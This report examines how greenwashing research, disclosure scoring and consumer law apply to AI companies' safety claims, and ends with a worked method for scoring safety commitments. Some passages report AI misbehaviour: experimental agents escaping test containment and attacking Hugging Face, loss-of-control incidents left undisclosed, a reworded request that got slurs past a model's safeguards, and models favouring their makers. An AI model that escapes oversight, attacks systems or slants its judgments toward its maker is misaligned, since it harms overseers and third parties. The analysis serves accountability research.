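A company that discloses nothing scores zero, the same as one that discloses everything. Leaving out the silent companies barely changed the study's results, but anyone scoring a single company should report separately whether it disclosed anything. The data firm Trucost also estimated the damage figures largely from each company's revenue in each industry, so a railroad with unusually clean trains could look as harmful as its competitors.

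### Comparing public statements with lobbying

A company that advertises its climate targets while lobbying against climate laws gives people a reason to doubt the advertisements. LobbyMap, a database run by the think tank InfluenceMap, collects evidence of companies' positions on climate policies. Calamai and colleagues describe how Morio and Manning tried to automate this work. Their software had to find pages in company documents where the company takes a position, identify the policy and place the position on a five-point scale from strong support to opposition. It scored between 31% and 57%, depending on how strictly Morio and Manning counted errors.

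Morio and Manning suggested that a company with mixed positions might be greenwashing, but they did not test this. A company can support a carbon tax and oppose a badly designed subsidy without contradicting itself. LobbyMap also doesn't cover every statement a company makes, and some companies pay think tanks to argue for them.

A similar comparison for AI would use letters to legislators, lobbying filings and the positions of trade associations on bills such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Opposing a safety bill is, on its own, weak evidence that a company is insincere. Publicly endorsing independent audits and then asking a legislator to delete a bill's audit requirement would be much stronger evidence.

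### Vague statements and deceptive ones

The central weakness of this research is the lack of a dataset of verified greenwashing, according to Calamai and colleagues. Without one, researchers can test whether their software detects vague sentences, but not whether it detects misleading companies.

A program that flags vague statements can miss false ones. If a company reports that it emitted 40,000 tonnes last year when it emitted 90,000, the program would pass the statement because it is specific. It would flag a small company that honestly writes that it hopes to do better. Specific statements are also too common to identify the honest companies. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which used language models to classify corporate climate texts, found that 77.6% of firms gave specific, verifiable disclosures.

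Other signals have similar problems. One method gave a high greenwashing score to a tweet that only invited people to read about a company's commitment to a low-carbon future. A better-grounded study found that companies that had broken environmental rules published longer, more positive and harder-to-read reports than companies with clean records. This is useful evidence about the average violator, but many honest companies also publish long, positive reports.

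A proper dataset of greenwashing would be hard to build. People disagree about what counts as greenwashing, the facts needed to judge a claim may be spread over several documents, and researchers who publicly accuse a company risk a defamation suit. Calamai and colleagues suggest starting from rulings by regulators, courts and advertising authorities. Such a dataset would overrepresent companies that someone chose to investigate, but its labels would be based on evidence.

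There are even fewer established cases of misleading claims by AI companies. California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of misleading the public, and if the state wins, the judgment could provide one of the first.

### Classifying statements by AI companies

The same steps work on AI companies' texts. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI safety frameworks, quotes the first two passages below, both from Anthropic. The third is from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on that model. The fourth is from the 2023 White House commitments.

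| Passage | Type | Specific? | Evidence that would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Conditional commitment | Fairly, though someone must judge whether a model is capable enough to trigger it | Training logs and security records; release dates give outsiders a rough check |
| "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness" | Action | No: it gives no dates, reviewer or results | The reviewer's reports; records of thefts and break-ins |
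| "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" | Outcome | Partly: the system card ties it to one bias test | Results from outside testers |
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | Commitment | No | Budgets, staff numbers and releases the teams delayed |

The cheap-talk index would leave out the third passage, which reports an outcome. It would count two of the other three as vague, for a score of 67%. The one it would count as specific is the promise to pause, which Anthropic later withdrew. Specific wording makes it easier to tell when a company has broken a promise, but it doesn't make the company more likely to keep one.

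A program that rates only the current version of a framework would also miss what the company has removed. *Silent Revision* quotes another promise from an earlier Anthropic framework: "In the security context, we will delete model weights." This was a last resort for a dangerous model that the company couldn't secure. Anthropic dropped it after announcing that it was removing hard unilateral commitments in general, but the announcement didn't name this one. Software that compares the old and new versions would find the deletion immediately, and a person could then check whether the announcement had mentioned it.

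Outside evidence already exists on the claim about stereotyped outputs. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) found in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 answered a reworded request with a list of ethnic slurs, and did so again in four repeats. They count this as a counterexample. It contradicts the claim if the claim is read as a general promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic misreported its bias test result.

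Moshood and colleagues tried to trace safety claims through the system cards of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Software picked out 178 candidate statements about self-harm, violence and bias, and human reviewers accepted only 56 as claims. Outsiders could test 29 of these by prompting the models. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or tests that outsiders couldn't repeat. An existing safety benchmark covered 17 of the 29.

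The researchers then sent each model 1,836 reworded requests. Automated judges reported 312 cases (8.5% of all responses) in which a model had refused the original request but complied with the new version. When people checked these cases, only 19 (about 0.5% of all responses) were real failures. Without that check, the researchers would have accused the companies of sixteen times as many failures as the evidence supported. The 19 real failures still contradicted six of the nine claims that this kind of test could check.

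### Language models as graders

Human experts did the grading for the Future of Life Institute's index, which found that AI companies' actions on safety fall short of their rhetoric. Grading by language model is far cheaper. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) assessed the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Its system searches the web for documents on each topic, has three language models classify the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and uses the majority classification.

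xAI was among the top companies, with about 80%, although the AI Safety Index gave it an F the following July. Both results could be right, because the Atlas measures how much a company documents and the index also covers what it does. The Atlas found large gaps in documentation of deceptive behaviour by models. That topic is worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50, and the models lost 148 of them.

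The Atlas's weights also let us try the selective-disclosure measure on AI. Its table lists 36 items worth 100 points. Suppose a company documents every item except five: weapons risks, cyber risks, manipulation, deception and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It has disclosed 86% of the items, worth 78% of the points, so its score is only 0.08. The railroad left out five pollutants and scored 0.30. The scores differ because Trucost's weights reflect estimates of how much damage each pollutant does, whereas the Atlas gives a description of a model's architecture as many points as its jailbreak results. Until someone can estimate the harm associated with each item, the measure will depend heavily on opinions about what matters.

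Mamirov and colleagues don't report how often their graders agreed with people. Other studies give some indication:

| Study | What language models graded | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Semitsu and colleagues** | How similar pairs of AI policy documents are, mostly from governments | Differed by 1 to 2 points on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| ***An Open Pipeline*** | AI models' answers, using detailed scoring rules | About as good as between two people |
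| ***Safer or Luckier?*** | The safety of AI models' answers | 62% to 71% |

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) comes closest to the task of grading a safety framework. Its three experts mostly agreed with one another, but the five language models did not agree with the experts. The experts saw the models' summaries before scoring, which should have made agreement easier, and they checked only two pairs of documents.

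Of the other two studies, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) got a better result than *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), perhaps partly because it used newer models. Both tested a different skill, judging an answer that the graders could see in full. A company's safety framework describes things that happen outside the document, so a grader can judge the wording perfectly and still be wrong about the company.

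No published study appears to measure how closely language models' scores of AI companies' safety frameworks match people's. SaferAI's human reviewers have already scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which gives 780 scores to compare with a model's. Because those scores are public, they may be in the model's training data. A fair test would use new frameworks and keep the human scores private until the model had scored them too.

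A company's model shouldn't grade that company's documents, because it may be biased towards its maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to describe their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did.

A grader also needs the right documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) checked how developers of code-writing models disclose the ethics of their sourcing. It found no evidence on 55% of the points it checked when it used only model cards, and on 34% after it followed references to technical papers and other pages. A grader that reads only model cards would give many companies a zero for information they published elsewhere.

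### How companies could write for the grader

Once companies know that software will score their reports, they can change the wording without changing anything else. Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies already adjust their language for algorithms, and give this as a reason to use a language model instead of a list of keywords. But companies can also learn which wording a language model scores highly.

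A company could easily lower its score on the cheap-talk index without removing any vague promises. If 24 of its 40 commitments are vague, it scores 60%. Adding 40 precise but trivial commitments, such as the dates of its staff training courses, would cut the score to 30%. Longer text may also help the company, since *Safer or Luckier?* found that wordiness can sway language-model judges even when it adds no information. In tests on green marketing claims, swapping a few words or letters was enough to mislead the software.

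Mamirov and colleagues argue that their system is harder to game because it requires detail and uses three graders. Requiring detail does stop a company from earning full marks with a bare disclaimer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found many disclaimers such as a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested it. But a company can still describe an easy test in detail. Using three graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and language models may well all overrate long, confident prose.

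Some of the changes companies make to score well with a grader would be welcome. If a company replaces "we take security seriously" with "an outside firm will test our security every March", outsiders can check whether it did so. If the new sentence goes into the company's safety framework, California law also requires the company to keep to it. Stelling and colleagues found current frameworks so vague that readers often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments, so even a cynical effort to sound specific could be an improvement.

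A reviewer can make the unhelpful kind less rewarding by counting each distinct promise once, giving trivial ones little weight, and reporting the number of vague promises alongside the percentage. The company in the example would then still have 24 vague promises. The reviewer can also test the grader by rewriting a document in longer or plainer language without changing any facts. If the score changes much, the grader is responding to style.

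People should check everything the software flags and a random sample of the passages it approves. In Moshood and colleagues' study, people checked only the responses the judges had flagged, so they could correct false accusations but could not find failures the judges had missed. A review of company documents with the same gap would favor the companies that had best learned to write text the software approves.

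## Why companies advertise partial measures, and what restrains them

The cruise line Royal Caribbean once cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed the system on 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Software that detects vague wording would probably not flag a specific, true claim like this.

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, use this example to define greenwashing as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record and withholding the bad, so that people think too well of the company. The definition excludes outright lies. They cite the environmental marketing firm TerraChoice, which examined 1,018 products in large American and Canadian stores and concluded that all but one made false or potentially misleading claims. The most common fault, found in 57% of the products,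 was calling a product green because of one feature while ignoring others that might matter more.

### Who boasts, who confesses and who says nothing

Lyon and Maxwell built an economic model of this choice. It works as follows:

1. A company has two activities, and each turns out well or badly for the environment. Everyone knows the odds.
2. The company may learn a result before the public does. Outsiders can't tell whether it has.
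3. The company decides which results to publish. It can't lie, but it can leave things out.
4. Investors value the company on what it published, allowing for the chance that it is hiding a failure.
5. If the company published one good result and nothing else, an activist investigates. If the activist exposes a hidden failure, a boycott or hostile campaign costs the company money.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist punishes a company only for publicising its good results selectively, so a company that publishes nothing is not punished. Lyon and Maxwell chose this rule because they thought real activists often behave this way. At the 2002 Earth Summit, activists gave BP a mock award for advertising its renewable energy, while Exxon, a vocal climate change sceptic, attracted less attention.

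A company that knows only of good results publishes them, and one that knows only of bad results stays silent. The difficult case is a company that knows it has one of each. Suppose a good result adds $10 million to its value, a bad one adds nothing, and the company has an even chance of learning each result early. The activist has a 25% chance of exposing and punishing a selective boast. If the campaign would cost $8 million, the expected penalty is $2 million, and if it would cost $40 million, the expected penalty is $10 million. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas then give these values, in millions of dollars, with the company's best choice in bold:

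| Chance that an activity turns out well | Expected penalty | Publish only the good result | Publish both | Publish neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A: 10%** | 2 | 9.0 | **10.0** | 1.1 |
| | 10 | 1.0 | **10.0** | 1.1 |
| **Company B: 50%** | 2 | **11.3** | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| | 10 | 5.0 | **10.0** | 6.7 |
| **Company C: 80%** | 2 | **14.7** | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| | 10 | 8.0 | 10.0 | **12.7** |

The $11.3 million for Company B depends on what investors infer from a single good result. They see a two-thirds chance that B doesn't know the other result and a one-third chance that it is hiding a failure. An unknown result is worth $5 million on average and a failure is worth nothing, so investors value the missing result at $3.3 million and the company at $13.3 million. Subtracting the expected penalty leaves $11.3 million.

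Company A publishes everything under either penalty. Nobody expected much of it, so a proven success raises its value a lot and an admitted failure lowers it only a little. Investors already assume that Company C does well, so publishing a success adds little to its value, while admitting a failure takes a lot away.

Under the light penalty, B and C both advertise their successes and leave out their failures. The heavy penalty stops both from doing this. B then publishes its failure too, so investors learn the truth about it. C publishes nothing, so investors no longer learn even about its success. A company with a 97% chance of success would publish nothing even under the light penalty.

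C can safely stay silent because investors think it may not know its own results. If C had a 90% chance of learning each result, investors would suspect it was hiding something, and silence would be worth only $5.7 million. C would then publish both results. This is why Lyon and Maxwell see a case for governments to promote environmental management systems, which help companies measure their own impact. In the model, a company has no reason to adopt such a system voluntarily. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Magali Delmas, who found that many American companies declined to adopt ISO 14001, a well-known system, because they wanted to limit public access to information about their performance.

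The model assumes investors are cleverer than most audiences. If they took B's boast at face value, it would be worth $13 million after the light penalty. The model also holds the companies' behavior fixed, so it can't show whether fear of exposure leads them to pollute less.

### Does scrutiny make companies hide their targets?

There is fairly good evidence that pressure makes companies with poor records disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study by Reid and Toffel of disclosures to the Carbon Disclosure Project (now CDP), which found that companies in sensitive industries such as oil and utilities responded more to shareholder resolutions against them than other companies did. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the major oil companies doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters, though only Exxon had to describe the spill.

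There is less evidence of greenhushing, which means keeping quiet about environmental work or targets for fear of criticism. Lyon and Maxwell quote John Peloza's interviews with corporate social responsibility managers. Many worried that promoting their work would look self-serving, and many said they did little or no promotion. The interviews show that managers have a motive for greenhushing, but not how many companies hide a climate target. Hidden targets are hard to count because a researcher who finds no published target can't easily tell whether the company has a private one.

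The companies that missed their 2020 climate targets faced almost no penalty, which gave others little reason to hide their own targets. In the model, when the expected penalty is zero, every company with a mixed record advertises its successes. Greenhushing, or keeping quiet about climate efforts, should therefore be more common where companies face lawsuits or organised campaigns than where nobody checks.

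The model also helps explain why studies disagree about whether cleaner companies disclose more. Clean companies have more good news to publish but also more to lose by publishing a mixed record. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that researchers should expect no simple relationship between environmental performance and disclosure. This is another reason not to treat an AI company's silence as evidence of poor safety, especially if the company has a good reputation to protect.

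### Do companies that buy offsets cut their own emissions?

Carbon credits are a partial measure that is easy to advertise, because a company can buy them without changing anything else it does. Ostfeld argues that credits have let companies, particularly in the extractive industries, signal climate ambition while keeping their core business the same. Transparency International and the Waverly Street Foundation funded Ostfeld's paper.

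Ostfeld's account of the market's history makes the suspicion plausible. BP and other large emitters founded the International Emissions Trading Association in 1999 to promote carbon trading, and it later helped set up the carbon standard that Verra now runs. Buyers also have a say in the rules. In 2024 a representative of Volkswagen ClimatePartner sat on an advisory group for that standard, and Volkswagen is the seventh-largest buyer of credits to date, according to figures Ostfeld takes from Carbon Market Watch.

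Buying a credit for every tonne it emits does give a company a reason to pollute less, because each tonne then costs it money, but the reason is weak at the 2025 average price of about $6 a credit. If avoiding a tonne would cost a factory $50, the company saves $44 by buying a credit instead.

Lyon and Maxwell describe a study, by Lyon and Eun-Hee Kim, of a voluntary scheme run by the US Department of Energy. From 1995 to 2003, the electric utilities that took part reported reductions in greenhouse gases, but their actual emissions rose. Emissions fell at utilities that stayed out. The scheme let companies report on individual projects, so a utility could legally list its successes and leave out its total emissions.

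These utilities were reporting reductions, not buying credits, and growing companies may have been more likely to join. Any comparison of offset buyers with other companies has the same problem. A buyer might cut its emissions faster because it is richer or has more climate staff, and it might have done so without credits. A buyer whose emissions are rising may have bought credits because it was growing. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to follow similar companies from before their first purchase.

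It also matters who funds such a comparison. Firms that sell or rate credits benefit if buyers look responsible, while a campaign against offsets has an interest in showing that buyers do little to cut their own emissions. Either could choose the companies and years that suit its case, or leave out scope 3 emissions.

### Safetywashing

Adam Scholl's forum post *Safetywashing* (2022), which shares its title with the later benchmark study by Ren and colleagues, applied the idea of greenwashing to AI. Scholl begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist but warns that the spending claim comes from a book hostile to the company.

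Scholl expected the same thing to happen in AI. As more money and attention go to making AI safe, more people have a reason to present their work as safer than it is. The post's example is a company that was training models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's argument, the work would collect feedback about what people want and help AI systems act on it. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but hadn't spoken to anyone there and admitted the guess could be wrong.

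Scholl also concedes that greenwashing often does some good. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels save money on laundry, but Scholl thinks the signs probably help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. Similarly, an AI filter that a company installs mainly for publicity may still stop some people from misusing the model.

In the comments, one reader recalled hearing the word often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl may not have coined it. A later commenter called the post a critical first step but said it did not prepare people for how companies and wishful thinkers adapt once others start looking for the behaviour.

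The word "safetywashing" is also easier to misuse than "greenwashing". Anyone with the right data can check whether a company's emissions fell, but AI researchers disagree about which work makes AI safer. If a company reduces bias in its chatbot and calls this safety work, someone who worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control might call the announcement safetywashing. But the chatbot is safer for the people it used to treat unfairly, and the company may honestly believe that present harms matter most. The accusation is fair if the company presents the work as protection against a danger it doesn't address, but not merely because the critic would have chosen a different problem.

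### Two partial safeguards

Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 security to a model in May 2025, just after narrowing the kinds of insider theft that this security had to prevent. It argued that the excluded kinds mattered little to the risks in question. A customer who heard only about the stricter security might assume it was meant to stop theft by any employee. The safeguard was real, but it covered insider theft less fully than the earlier wording had promised.

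The second case is in dispute. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company put safeguards in the models it released but deliberately omitted or removed them during training and experiments. In July, experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.

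Testers have good reason to remove some of a model's safeguards, because they can't measure how well it could break into a computer if it refuses every request to do so. But they then depend entirely on isolating the model and watching what it does. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

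Responding to the lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company takes misalignment seriously (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Other labs may well have the same problem. That would help show whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not whether it had described its own precautions accurately.

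### When a partial claim becomes misleading

Every safety claim is partial, since no company can describe all its risks in one announcement. A partial claim is honest if readers can see its limits. Suppose a company has advanced wastewater treatment on only three of its 26 ships. It can fairly say, "We treat wastewater with advanced systems on our three Alaskan ships." Calling itself "a leader in wastewater treatment" would give a false impression, even if those three ships have the best equipment in the industry.

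Companies need to state the limits of a measure where readers will see them. Anthropic published its change to the insider rule and gave a reason, so it did not hide the exclusion. But it would still be misleading to advertise "protection against theft" to customers and mention the exception only in a policy document that few of them read.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, Xinhua reports, while Hugging Face said someone had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that no customer of either company was affected. Adding "OpenAI's own" before "customer data" would have prevented this.

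What the company knew also matters. If it had no evidence of a weakness, its claim was a mistake, and a correction may be enough. Leaving the weakness out is much harder to excuse if the company's own staff had reported it a month earlier. Outsiders usually can't tell these cases apart without internal records, which regulators and courts can demand.

### Europe's ban on carbon-neutral products

The European Union has banned one kind of partial climate claim since 27 September 2026. Companies may not claim to consumers, based on offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions. The ban is part of the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive and covers all 27 member states, as Climate Focus' *Beyond 'Carbon Neutral'* explains.

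An airline is free to buy a perfect credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide from a flight, but it would still break the rule by calling the flight carbon neutral on that basis. French officials told a webinar in June that such claims must rest on the product's actual carbon footprint, according to CosmeticOBS's *Impact, comparison, brand and stocks in Directive (EU) 2024/825*.

The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that the new ban on offset claims is part of a consumer-law blacklist of practices that are illegal in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that the claim influenced a buyer. The blacklist also covers generic claims such as "eco-friendly". A company may use one only if it explains the claim clearly on the same label or advertisement, or can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance", for example by meeting the standard for the EU's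 official ecolabel.

Other claims need a case-by-case assessment. A claim breaks the law if it deceives the average consumer, or is likely to, and would lead that consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission stresses that a claim can break the law "even if the information is factually correct". Pictures count too, so a company could mislead people with a photograph of a rainforest.

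These general rules predate the new directive and apply to every industry, so an AI company could already break them by misleading European consumers about its chatbot's safety. But the rules cover only what companies tell consumers in connection with a product. They don't cover sales to other businesses, and they usually don't cover a sustainability report for investors unless the company uses the same information in its advertising. They probably wouldn't cover a safety framework written for governments and researchers either.

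The new law makes no exception for packaging printed before the deadline, according to Bird & Bird's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive*. Three-quarters of products on the EU market carry a green claim, and more than half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded, according to figures in the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*. The bureau, an environmental campaign group, called on governments to apply the rules promptly. In June, some governments had not yet written them into national law.

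The EU planned two laws against greenwashing, but only one survived. Gros (2026) reports in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies may no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that a claim is true. A careful company could respond by saying nothing, as Company C does in the model.

Courts had begun to restrict these claims before the directive applied. A German court ruled that advertising a product as climate neutral is misleading unless the advertisement says whether the company cut its emissions or offset them, according to Devera, which sells help with carbon-footprint claims. The EU rule goes further, because explaining an offset-based claim doesn't make it lawful.

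### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI is based on two older laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled people when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The complaint also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened. If the state proves that OpenAI promised constant oversight, that delay will be strong evidence that the company didn't provide it.

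The state also points to incidents that OpenAI did not disclose. According to Xinhua, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Whether the omission misled anyone depends partly on how serious the other incidents were and on whether OpenAI had implied that its list was complete. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents.

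California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of any money or profits OpenAI gained from them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total could depend on how the court counts violations. A thousand violations by each defendant would bring a penalty of $5 million, which would have little effect on OpenAI. If the court counted a million misled customers as separate violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $5 billion.

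Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That case is closer to the selective boast in Lyon and Maxwell's model because it concerns product marketing.

| Rule | What someone has to prove | Would silence have kept the company safe? |
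|---|---|---|
| **EU ban on offset claims** | Nothing about the credits can justify the claim; the company needs evidence about the product's own footprint | Yes |
| **EU ban on generic green claims** | The company must demonstrate excellent performance, unless it explains the claim clearly | Yes |
| **EU general rule on misleading claims** | That the claim would mislead the average consumer into a different decision | Mostly, though leaving out important facts can also break the rule |
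| **German ruling on "climate neutral"** | The company must say whether it cut emissions or offset them | Yes |
| **California's Unfair Competition Law** | The state must prove an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Only against the claim that it misled people |
| **California's public nuisance law** | The state must prove interference with rights the public shares | No |

A law that punishes only misleading statements gives a cautious company a reason to say less. SB 53's rule against false statements has this weakness too, although the same law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids the problem because it concerns how the company ran its tests, so OpenAI could face it even if it had said nothing about oversight.

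However, the lawsuit could discourage companies from keeping good records. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to count. Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests that it would help to legally require AI companies to log every loss of control during testing, because a company could then no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know, and its silence would look much more suspicious.

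## A method for scoring AI safety commitments, worked through

To compare two AI companies, a reviewer needs to know what each one promised, how much of it the company has done, who checked, and whether the promise still stands. A simple formula can combine the last three. The one below is an illustration, not an existing standard, and other reviewers might reasonably choose different numbers.

### The steps

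1. Split each company document into single promises that an outsider could test. "We will test our models and publish the results" becomes two promises.
2. Record the date and version of each promise, and keep the original wording.
3. Rate implementation (v) from 0, if the company has done nothing, to 1, if it has done everything the current wording requires.
4. Choose the evidence factor (e). It is 0.25 if only the company reports the work, 0.5 if an auditor it chose confirms it, and 1 if an assigned auditor, subject to back-checks, confirms it.
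5. Estimate durability (d), the share of the original promise still in force.
6. Multiply the three numbers for each promise, then average the results:

score = mean of (v × e × d)

Reviewers have to score implementation against the current wording of a promise, because scoring it against the original wording and then multiplying by durability would count the same weakening twice. A withdrawn promise stays in the average with a durability of 0.

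The formula does not include the pledge's effect, because a company might have done the same work without the pledge. Reviewers should report that effect next to the score, though for most companies today they would have to write "unknown".

### Two fictional labs

Lab A and Lab B each promised to publish their test results, have a yearly audit and pause if a model reaches a danger threshold. No model has reached the threshold yet, so the reviewer can rate the pause promise only on how ready each lab is to keep it.

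Lab A published all its results, and an auditor it had chosen confirmed this. Its yearly audit covered three of the five areas it had promised. It says it has made half the preparations needed for a pause, but nobody has checked. A revision removed three of the five conditions in its original promise.

Lab B published 60% of its results, and its audit covered two of the five areas. An auditor it chose confirmed that it has made half the preparations for a pause, and it has kept its original wording. At both labs, an assigned auditor confirmed how much the yearly audit covered. At Lab B, an assigned auditor also confirmed the published results.

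| Promise | Lab A (v × e × d) | Lab A's score | Lab B (v × e × d) | Lab B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 1.0 × 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Yearly audit | 0.6 × 1.0 × 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.4 × 1.0 × 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Pause at a threshold (readiness only) | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.25 |
| **Mean** | | **0.38** | | **0.42** |

Lab A leads 0.70 to 0.50 on implementation alone. The discounts put Lab B ahead, mainly because it has better evidence. If Lab A had never weakened its promise to pause, it would score 0.41, still just behind Lab B.

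The last row measures only readiness. Without it, Lab A leads 0.55 to 0.50, so a reviewer should publish the average both with and without promises that no event has tested yet.

### Where the order flips back

Call the factor for a company-chosen auditor c and the factor for a self-report s. Lab A's three scores then add up to c + 0.6 + 0.2s, and Lab B's to 1 + 0.5c. Lab A leads when

c > 0.8 − 0.4s

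With s at 0.25, the order reverses when c exceeds 0.7. No sensible change to s alone would reverse it, because with c at 0.5, s would have to exceed 0.75, giving a company's own word more weight than an auditor's confirmation.

The Gujarat experiment gives a rough value for c but doesn't settle which lab ranks first. Duflo and colleagues found that 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. If we trust the other 71%, c is about 0.71, barely enough to put Lab A ahead. For soot and dust, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true share was 59%, so at most 44% of the favourable reports were true. With c at 0.44, Lab B is well ahead.

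The experiment also suggests that even an assigned auditor whose work is back-checked should score slightly below full marks, since about 6% of audits under the new system still falsely reported compliance. These figures come from factories' pollution readings, and AI audits could be more or less reliable.

Other choices also change the order:

| Change to the method | Lab A | Lab B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
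| None | 0.38 | 0.42 | B |
| Self-reports count 0.5 instead of 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 | B |
| Company-chosen auditors count 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | A |
| All evidence counts in full | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| The yearly audit gets half the total weight | 0.44 | 0.41 | A |
| Geometric mean instead of the ordinary average | 0.25 | 0.39 | B |
| Lowest score instead of the average | 0.05 | 0.25 | B |

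Small differences in judgement can also change the result. If the reviewer had given Lab A's yearly audit 0.7 for implementation instead of 0.6, the two labs would have tied.

Research on composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number, suggests that this is typical when scores are close. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten invented countries by 17 methods. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives to a plain average produced rankings similar to the plain average's, with correlations of 0.88 or more. Countries with very uneven results were the most sensitive to the choice of method, and Lab A's results are uneven in the same way. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a ranking of countries, ran similar tests on real data and found that the choice of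 weights and averaging method mattered most for a few countries, particularly in the middle of the table.

da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend publishing the range of ranks that each country gets under all the defensible methods. If the ranges are wide, they suggest reporting ranges or groups. Labs A and B can each come first or second, so a fair league table would put them in the same group.

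### The weights are invented

The most obvious objection to the method is that its numbers are made up. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, describes a long dispute between people who combine indicators into one score and people who prefer to list them separately. The second group mainly objects that the weights are arbitrary. Equal weights are open to the same objection. According to *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016), most composite indicators use ad hoc weights, usually equal ones, with a brief justification.

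How a reviewer splits up the promises also changes their weights. Suppose the reviewer divides the yearly audit promise into two, one to hire the auditor and one to cover all five areas, and gives each the original promise's score. Lab A now averages 0.44 and Lab B 0.41, so Lab A leads although neither lab has done anything differently. To prevent this, reviewers should sort promises into topics and fix each topic's weight before they score any lab.

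Even fixed weights don't determine how much each topic affects the ranking, as *Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains. Suppose ten labs all score between 0.55 and 0.65 on publishing tests, but anywhere from 0 to 0.9 on readiness to pause. Readiness to pause will largely decide the order, even if both topics have the same weight. The paper proposes measuring each component's influence statistically, which a reviewer could do once there are enough companies to compare.

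Some indices score each country with the weights that suit it best, an approach known as "benefit of the doubt". This would be a poor choice here because Lab A would put all its weight on the yearly audit and Lab B on publishing test results, so each would come first by its own weights. Lab A could also ignore the promise it had weakened.

A different problem is that the evidence factor can reward lying. If nobody checks, a company that honestly reports having done 40% of what it promised gets 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10. The same company would get 0.25 by falsely claiming to have done everything. Even if the reviewer gives the promise a zero whenever someone exposes a false claim, lying would still raise the company's expected score unless the chance of exposure was at least 60%.

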